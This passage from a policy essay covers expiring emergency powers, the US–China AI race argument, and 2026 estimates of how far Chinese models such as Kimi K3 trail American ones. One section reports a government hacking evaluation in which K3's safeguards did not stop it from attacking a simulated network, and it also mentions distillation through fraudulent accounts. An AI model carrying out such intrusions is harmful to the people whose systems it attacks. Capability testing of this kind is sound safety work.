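An American example covers a longer period. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. It gave the government wider surveillance and investigative powers. The Senate passed it 98 to 1. Some legislators were uneasy about parts of it, and Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire on December 31, 2005. Most of the Act, which ran to more than 150 sections, had no expiry date.

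After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent in March 2006. The two exceptions were "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another, and section 215, which let investigators demand business records. Congress set a new expiry date for these and for a 2004 provision on "lone wolf" suspects, who have no known link to a foreign group.

| Expiry date | What Congress did about the three provisions |
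|---|---|
| December 31, 2009 | Extended them four times, eventually to June 2015 |
| June 1, 2015 | Let them lapse, then restored them a day later with new limits |
| December 15, 2019 | Extended them by three months |
| March 15, 2020 | Let them lapse |

Until 2013 the renewals achieved little, partly because the public did not know what Congress was renewing. The National Security Agency was secretly using section 215 to collect records of most phone calls in the United States, and Congress extended the section in 2011 without openly debating the programme. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed it in June 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

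Section 215 was due to expire in 2015, so its supporters needed a new law to keep it, and opponents could demand changes in return. The USA FREEDOM Act, which became law on June 2, 2015, kept the section but ended the bulk collection of phone records. Snowden and the oversight board had supplied the evidence, and the expiry date forced Congress to respond to it.

The 2020 lapse had less to do with evidence. The House and the Senate passed different versions of a renewal, and the effort collapsed after President Trump threatened a veto. Investigators could still use the expired powers in cases begun before the deadline.

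### Do emergency powers usually end on time?

The largest record of emergency powers with expiry dates comes from the US National Emergencies Act of 1976. Congress passed it after finding that the country was still legally in four states of emergency, the oldest from 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

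Presidents have declared about 90 emergencies under the Act, and about half were still in force in 2025. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades. For most of that time, Congress ignored its duty to review emergencies every six months.

These numbers make the emergencies sound more dramatic than they are. Most are the legal basis for economic sanctions, which often have support in both parties and which Congress could put in ordinary laws. But an annual deadline that a president can meet by sending out a notice does little to make anybody reconsider.

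The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled against letting Congress do this without the president in 1983, and since then Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. In April 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid emergency, but he had already planned to end it a month later.

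Emergency powers in Britain and France also outlasted their first expiry dates. After bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in about two days. The Act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament renewed or replaced it until 2000, and then passed a permanent law with many of the same powers. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, at first for 12 days. It lasted almost two years, and ended only after the French parliament had moved some of the main emergency powers into ordinary law.

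Well-known cases like these overstate the problem, since a power that expires attracts little attention. Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary provisions ended by the promised date. The danger they addressed had visibly declined by then, whereas governments can always argue that terrorism or a hostile state remains a threat. A claim about AI would probably be more like a claim about terrorism or a hostile state, because there may be no equivalent of a daily case count to show that the emergency is over.

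### What makes an expiry date work

Whether an emergency power expires depends largely on who has to agree to renew it. An American president can extend a national emergency alone. The British government needed only its own majority in the Commons to keep the Coronavirus Act. Renewing the contested parts of the PATRIOT Act required a new law that both houses and the president would accept, and Congress limited those powers in 2015 and let them lapse in 2020. But when renewal is difficult, a political dispute can end a useful power as easily as a harmful one.

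Legislators also need new information and enough time to use it. In proposals published by the University of Birmingham, the researchers called for a separate debate on each renewal of the Coronavirus Act and for votes that could keep some powers and end others. An expiry date works better when somebody has the job of preparing for it. In Texas, a commission with its own staff examines state agencies before their expiry dates, usually every 12 years, and the legislature has abolished dozens of agencies.

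The length of an emergency law should fit the emergency. New Law Journal (2022) reported that a committee of MPs that reviewed the Coronavirus Act concluded that governments should explain why a proposed expiry date is proportionate. The Act's two-year term was long for a virus whose spread could change within weeks. A proposed ten-year moratorium on American states' AI laws would be longer still, in a field that changes from month to month.

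Expiry dates can also make it easier to pass a bad law. A legislator who doubts an emergency power may vote for it because it is temporary, but by the time it is due to end, police and agencies may have come to rely on it. Of the 16 PATRIOT Act provisions that Congress called temporary in 2001, 14 became permanent at the first serious review. Legislators who are asked to act quickly should therefore consider whether they could accept the power if it never expired.

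## The claim that the United States must beat China to advanced AI

Since 2017 American executives, officials and investors have argued that the United States must develop advanced AI before China does. They have used the argument to ask for military contracts, for controls on chip exports, for looser controls on chip exports, and for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. It often runs three propositions together:

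- China is advancing in AI.
- China is racing to build AGI.
- Whoever builds AGI first, even by a few months, will have a decisive advantage.

Few people doubt the first proposition. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that the best Chinese models are only two or three months behind the American ones. But a strong competitor does not by itself take away anyone's options. The third proposition makes the argument a closing-window claim, and the second affects how soon the window might close.

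### What Altman told intelligence officials

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The Newyorker* in April 2026 that Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, began warning American intelligence officials that same year that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way and that his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for a source, Altman answered "I've heard things", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* reports that he promised proof but never supplied it. An official who investigated found no such project and concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

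Altman answered the profile in a blog post, and AIChief's *Sam Altman Hits Back at 'Incendiary' New Yorker Amid Home Attack* reports that he found it incendiary. Landymore doesn't report any reply from him about the Chinese project. The official is unnamed and could have missed a secret programme, but Altman was responsible for producing the evidence, since he described a threat that nobody could verify and asked for money for his own company.

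Also in 2017, Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, proposed raising money by playing China, Russia and other powers off against one another. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which any country that did not fund OpenAI would be in danger. OpenAI dropped the idea after employees threatened to quit. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow relays the company's defence that the proposal was one of many it considered for a time. If OpenAI had carried it out, it would have helped start the race that Altman said was already under way.

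### The commission of 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body set up by Congress, made a more careful case. Its leaders were Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and have often lost it by the time they know more. They added that "America's room for maneuver is shrinking".

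The 2021 Final Report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade and said China was already a peer of the United States in many areas. It noted that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made most of the world's most advanced chips. It called for $40 billion for AI research, about $35 billion for American chip factories, and armed forces and intelligence agencies that were "AI-ready" by 2025.

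The point about chips was the strongest. Anyone can check where the factories are, and new ones take years to build, so a country that waited for a blockade to build more would start too late. But this danger has little to do with AGI, because a blockade would hurt carmakers and hospitals even if nobody ever built AGI.

### Chip controls without a stopping point

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials quoted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cited China's weapons programmes, its surveillance of its own citizens and its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. None of them mentioned AGI, although Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) traces the policy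 partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently.

Three weeks before the rules came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department used his words to explain its new approach, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). The old approach was a "sliding scale" that kept rivals a few generations behind. William Reinsch, in CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, complained that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American companies, which rely on export revenue. The new approach also gives officials no way to know when they have done enough, whereas under the old one they could check whether the country was two generations ahead.

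The rules took effect within two weeks, while the public had 60 days to comment. The government had a good reason to act first, because Chinese companies could have stockpiled chips during a long public debate. It could also relax the rules later, although Chinese companies would still know that they needed their own suppliers.

### "Situational Awareness" and the campaign against SB 1047

In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued explicitly that the United States must beat China to AGI. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China can compete for it once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants, and much better security at American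 AI companies.

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that, without better security, the AI companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that the damage would be irreversible. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders cannot tell whether he was right because successful espionage leaves no public record.

Later in 2024, seven years after Altman's meetings, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In an analysis of the race argument for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission gave no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

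In California, opponents used the race argument against SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models rather than the riskiest uses, so it is hard to know how much the warning about China influenced him.

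Even people who think it vital to stay ahead of China can doubt that such a law would change the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules is too small to matter. If the United States leads by six months and testing delays each new model by two weeks, the lead shrinks to five and a half months. The delays would add up if developers could not start on one model until they had tested the last, and two models a year would then use up the lead in about six years. That calculation assumes that Chinese companies face no delays, but Graylin notes that their government reviews models before public release.

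### The Action Plan and the ten-year moratorium

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to free American companies from the order.

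That spring and summer, Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Arbel and Tokson recount that the head of a trade organisation called it "important in the race against China", and that a lobbyist said a different system in every state would slow the country down. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, states that did not comply would have risked losing broadband money. Campaigners for children's online safety and for states' rights replied that consumers would suffer. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Engadget's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'* also describes the defeat.

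Companies can reasonably complain if fifty states write fifty different rules. But Congress could have solved that problem with one national law, so the moratorium would have failed Daniel Webster's test of "no choice of means". Its supporters also did not estimate how much the state laws would reduce the American lead.

Later in July, the White House released its *AI Action Plan*, which says the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Under the plan, federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules before giving it money, and limit awards where those rules might make the money less effective. Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025) quotes the plan as also saying that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. The administration was thus using funding to pursue part of what the Senate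 had rejected almost unanimously.

### Is China racing for AGI?

China's published plans suggest that AGI is not its priority. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, which aims mainly to get industries to use AI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's chief economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, which helped the countries that used them widely, regardless of which country had them first.

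Spending supports the same conclusion. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that says it wants to build AGI, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and Graylin calls the Chinese build-out a fraction of the size. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would probably require. It has even made companies seek approval to buy the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip that the American government now allows them to have. Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any H200s in China by spring 2026.

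All this makes a Chinese Manhattan Project unlikely, but some doubt remains. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want AGI, and they can try to build it without a state plan. Zhipu is also not representative of the whole industry, which includes much richer companies.

Low spending may partly be a result of the American controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on computing power when they have so few advanced chips. If so, lifting the controls because China is not racing might lead it to start. The H200 approvals are also ambiguous, since Beijing may be in no hurry or may want its companies to depend on Chinese chips that no foreign government can withhold.

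Aschenbrenner could accept all of this, because he forecasts what China will do once it understands what AGI is worth. His forecast should still lose some credibility each year that passes without signs of a major state effort, because such an effort would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Forecasts of Soviet missiles should have lost credibility in the same way by 1960.

American officials may also be making the forecast more likely to come true. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

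### Would a short lead be decisive?

Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Mateusz points out that being much stronger than an opponent is not enough to achieve such domination. The United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still failed to impose the governments it wanted.

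Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead in AI would last, because knowledge of how to build AI spreads to competitors. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the leader speeds up, its competitors may therefore speed up too.

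Some leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, both of which depend on factories, huge investments and skills that nobody can learn from a paper. This suggests the most durable part of the American lead is in hardware. Protecting that lead is a better argument for export controls than for exempting AI companies from safety rules.

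A military also needs time to use a lead. Graylin says that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work. If the United States were three months ahead, China could have an equally good model before American forces were using theirs. Arbel and Tokson say that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might be unable to disable them. They think a country could make a temporary military lead permanent only by crippling or subjugating its rival.

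### The reply from self-improving AI

Supporters of the race can reply that recursive self-improvement might make a small head start grow instead of shrinking. Whether it does depends on the shape of progress. Suppose that two countries follow exactly the same path, one of them six months behind:

| How ability grows | The leader's ability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| By the same amount each month, from zero | 2 times after one year, 1.3 times after two, 1.1 times after five |
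| It doubles every three months | Always 4 times |
| The first doubling takes six months, and each later one half as long as the one before | 2 times after six months, 3 times after nine, 5 times after ten and a half |

Only the growth in the last row would make a short lead decisive. That growth could not last long, because the doublings would become infinitely fast within a year. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would stop it first. Arbel and Tokson expect such limits to matter early and think rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. If electricity became the bottleneck, China would have an advantage, because according to Graylin it adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

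But the reply exposes a weakness in the argument about leaks. Most of Arbel and Tokson's examples involve work that a company had published or released. If a company used its best system only to build the next one, competitors would have nothing to distil and would have to steal the model or reinvent it. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up, mostly with help from AI, also makes self-improvement harder to dismiss, but a single speed-up does not show that others will follow, each sooner than the last. The third proposition is therefore unproven, but nobody has refuted it.

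Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead makes AI safer. Two countries in a close race would feel forced to abandon caution, whereas a country with a "healthy lead" could slow down at the most dangerous moment. But a lead adds safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the country must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between AI and people. A government that believes this would not slow down, so a longer lead would not make it safer.

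### A race that never ends

Other advocates of competition agree that there is no finish line. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, distinguish a definite race, such as a marathon, from an indefinite one, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In an indefinite race, either side can always recover, but being behind is dangerous at any moment. They fear that if China caught up with the United States in AI but did not expect to stay level, Xi Jinping might see a last chance to take Taiwan. They call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia".

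It is a serious answer to Arbel and Tokson, because even a temporary lead can be worth having. But if every loss is reversible, the claim justifies steady investment for decades, and the country has time to debate each law along the way.

The fear of claustrophobia can also affect China. Prasad and Welch recall that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected their position to get worse. By that logic, China might be most tempted to act when America is pulling ahead. Arbel and Tokson likewise warn that a country that expects its rival to build a superweapon may strike before the weapon is ready.

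### Who gains from the argument

Companies that sell AI to the military gain from fear of China. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a defence contract worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir, which made similar arguments, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Other companies want lighter regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing. The notes included the talking point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 twelve former security officials made a similar case against new competition laws. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. China was itself tightening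 competition rules for Alibaba and Tencent at the time. More recently, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they say would help China.

Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essays. It invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which were likely to rise in value if people took his advice. According to Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (2026), the fund reportedly managed over $1.5 billion by May 2026 but lost most of its value in July. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that by November he was exploring plans to rebuild it. We can't tell from the fund's profits or losses whether he is right about superintelligence.

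Companies on both sides of the dispute over chip exports have a commercial stake in it. Nvidia, which calls the controls "misguided", would sell more chips without them. Anthropic wants tighter controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. In an essay about two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic urged democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

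Some research institutes that shaped the controls also had a funder with strong views. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks, supported RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group whose former staff helped design the policy. The foundation also paid for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation earns nothing from chip controls, but strong beliefs about catastrophic risk can bias people as much as a financial interest can.

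Transformer's article discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder and funds the centre where the author is a resident journalist. The article criticises a policy that the foundation's grantees promoted, so the funding is no reason to distrust it on that point. Its attacks on companies that resist regulation suit the funder better. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, which gives him unusual knowledge of the country and perhaps a preference for trade with it.

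Everyone in this argument has a stake in it, so pointing out their interests cannot settle it. Altman offered only his word in 2017, but Nvidia and Anthropic mostly argue from facts that other people can check. Nvidia and Anthropic also agree that America must win, but their agreement is weak evidence because both benefit when governments believe it.

### One premise, opposite policies

President Biden's advisers concluded from the race with China that the United States should not let China have its chips, while several of President Trump's advisers have concluded that it should sell them to China. Both groups wanted America to win, but they defined winning differently.

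| What winning means | How America could lose | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | China gets there sooner | Restrict chips and protect the companies' secrets |
| Having the world use American technology | Other countries adopt Chinese systems | Export chips and software widely |
| Staying ahead at every moment | China gains even a temporary advantage | Keep investing, without a final date |

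The first view depends on AGI being close and decisive. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own.

Chip controls may push China to become self-sufficient sooner, while exporting chips may strengthen the companies that America is trying to beat. Someone who believes that AGI is near should worry more about strengthening those companies, and someone who doubts it can reasonably worry more about Chinese self-sufficiency.

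It is inconsistent, though, to use the urgency of one view to justify the policies of the other. If AGI is not close, the United States and China are competing mainly for customers, and Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has few of the network effects that tie customers to the first company in a market. Graylin cites figures from the coding tool Cursor showing that its users' favourite model changed nearly every month in 2025. A company that loses customers this month can win them back with a better model, so competition for market share is no reason for Congress to skip a debate about safety.

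## Kimi K3 and the measurement of China's distance from the leaders, 2026

Claims about Chinese AI are easier to check than claims about Soviet missiles were, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights by July 27. Some commentators concluded that the American lead had almost disappeared. A week later, British and American government testers reported that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. That result was clear but covered only hacking, and estimates of how far China was behind overall still ranged from weeks to a year.

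### What Moonshot claimed

Moonshot AI conceded in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users would notice the difference. Moonshot published scores on 35 tests. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to the analyst scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot's concession is more convincing than its scores because the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to exaggerate K3's performance.

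The claim grew as others repeated it. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported that Moonshot said K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot had written this only about speeding up the small programs that run on AI chips. Gordon also called K3 a "Mythos-level model", after an Anthropic model so good at hacking that only selected organisations could use it. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper and is an investor in Moonshot, and it had just released a new model of its own.

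On July 17, share prices fell by more than 6% in Taiwan and 4% in Japan, the broadcaster KRDO reported. An index of American chip companies ended the day 20% below its recent peak, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). The index lost only 1.6% that day, so most of the fall had come earlier. South Korea's market was closed on July 17 but had dropped by 6.4% and 8.9% on two earlier days that week (Newsday, 2026).

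Moonshot's lower prices also gave investors reason to sell. The company charged $15 for an amount of output that cost $50 from Fable 5. A cheaper model that is nearly as good can reduce American companies' profits even if it never catches up.

### What the government testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint preliminary assessment of K3's hacking ability on July 23 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

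The assessment used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards turning each one into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Breaking into it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The assessment compared K3 with Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking.

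| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The testers concluded that K3 was "significantly below" the leading models. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. The testers also found K3 dangerous, because its one success showed that it could break into small, badly defended networks if someone gave it a way in, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

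The assessment covered only hacking, and the simulated network had no defenders. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. This was the right way to compare what the two countries can build, but it is a less useful guide to what criminals can use, since the public versions of the American models have those safeguards on.

CAISI's parent department runs the controls on chip exports to China and would probably welcome a finding that China was behind. However, ExploitBench is public, so other people can repeat the test, and the result fits what Moonshot said about K3's overall ability. The assessment's text doesn't state the gap in months, but Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), said it had found that K3 was about six months behind in hacking. He may have estimated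 this from the assessment's chart of progress over time.

### The year's estimates

To estimate the gap, CAISI first infers each model's ability and each problem's difficulty from which models solved which problems, so it can compare models that were tested on different problems. Then it looks for an American model with the same ability as the Chinese one and counts the months between their releases. In CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the method to Zhipu's model.

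The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its own index. It has used the index to compare Chinese models with American ones and, in Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models on hacking alone. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared them using METR's data on how long a task models can complete, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

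Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, expresses the gap between Chinese and American AI as a percentage of performance, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a later figure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a wide range in its report *Red Lines*, which Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave his own estimate in *On Kimi K3*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might grow.

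| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 with American models | about 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | open and closed models | 4 months |
| AISI, July | open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
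| Mozilla, September | open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, July | Chinese and American performance | 9% in May, 6% in June |
| China Daily, October | Chinese and American performance | about 3% |
| Center for a New American Security | Chinese and American models | 3 to 12 months |
| McGuire, July | Chinese and American models | 6 to 8 months |
| Mowshowitz, July | K3 and the best closed models | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
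| Ahmed, November | Chinese models and their competitors | may reach 9 months |

Three of the shortest estimates compare open models with closed ones, regardless of which country made them. Newspapers report the results as China's distance from America because the best open models are Chinese. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. But Edwards and Emberson reached almost the same figure as Mozilla by a different method.

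### How the choice of tests changes the answer

DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was only about two months behind the leaders. CAISI estimated about eight months, mainly because it used different tests. One of them, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot train a model on the answers, and because it chose its tests before it saw any results.

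Some tests have also become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. On three sets of high-school competition problems, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. A company that reports mostly tests like these will appear close to the leaders even if it is far behind on harder work.

For the same reason, nobody can read a gap in percentage points as a number of months. Suppose a leader is exactly one year ahead, and a year of progress multiplies a model's odds of solving any given problem by ten. The gap in scores then depends on how hard the test is:

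| Test | Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1% | 9% | 8 points |
| Medium | 24% | 76% | 52 points |
| Nearly saturated | 91% | 99% | 8 points |

The leader is a year ahead in every row. A fall in the gap from 6% to 3% could therefore mean that Chinese models were catching up, or only that both countries' models were approaching the maximum score. Bloomberg Intelligence published its 6% figure in the same week that the government testers found a gap of 44 points on ExploitBench.

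Even with a carefully built index, it is difficult to convert a gap in points into months. Edwards and Emberson found that open models were eight points behind the best models on Epoch AI's index. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an eight-point gain should take about seven months. But the gap counted directly from release dates was four months, presumably because the leaders gained those eight points unusually fast in early 2026.

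### Backward- and forward-looking gaps

Most of the estimates in months are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. People who worry about being overtaken need the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability.

Suppose the leader's best model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and the follower's best model can complete four-hour tasks. Suppose also that the length of task the leader's models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR recently estimated for AI in general. Four hours is a quarter of 16, so the follower is two doublings behind, and the backward-looking gap is 2 × 3.6 = 7.2 months.

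The forward-looking gap depends on the follower's own speed:

| Follower's doubling time | Forward-looking gap | When the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months | 4.8 months | after 14.4 months |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | never |
| 6 months | 12 months | never |

The last column differs from the second because the leader keeps improving. If China is seven months behind, it would lead in seven months only if the United States stopped advancing.

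A backward-looking gap can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. If the length of the tasks the leader can do doubles every seven months, a six-month lead lets it do tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower can. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, a four-month lead lets it do tasks 2.2 times as long. Mowshowitz made this point about K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

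The measured gap also depends on the date. Companies release big models only every few months, so a follower looks closest just after its own launch and then appears to fall behind until its next one. Measuring at K3's launch therefore made China's gap look smaller than usual. This timing effect may explain some of Epoch AI's wide range.

### Distillation, computing power and unreleased models

A follower that learns from the leader's models can stay close without being able to overtake the leader. According to McGuire, the White House says that Moonshot trained K3 partly by distillation, using data it had obtained illicitly from American companies. He adds that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests distillation but doesn't prove it, because K3 could also have learned to do this from the large amount of Claude's writing on the internet.

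The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than on Moonshot's own tests. That is plausible, since American companies block many requests for hacking help, which leaves competitors less to copy. If so, a crackdown on distillation could lengthen the forward-looking gap without changing how good Chinese models are today. Ahmed lists such a crackdown and export controls among the pressures on Chinese companies.

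Epoch AI says a company with fewer chips finds it harder to run experiments, train larger models and serve many users, though it can partly compensate by using its chips more efficiently. Moonshot says K3's design and training turn computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as those of its earlier model, K2. But it recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI chips at once, and test scores do not measure how many copies of a model a country can run.

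Public estimates of the gap are probably too low because they leave out unreleased models. Tech Jacks Solutions reports Epoch AI's view that American companies have advanced models that outsiders cannot compare. If an American company waits three months to release a model and a Chinese company releases its model at once, a true gap of nine months will look like six. Chinese companies could also keep their best models private, which would have the opposite effect.

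### What open weights let outsiders check

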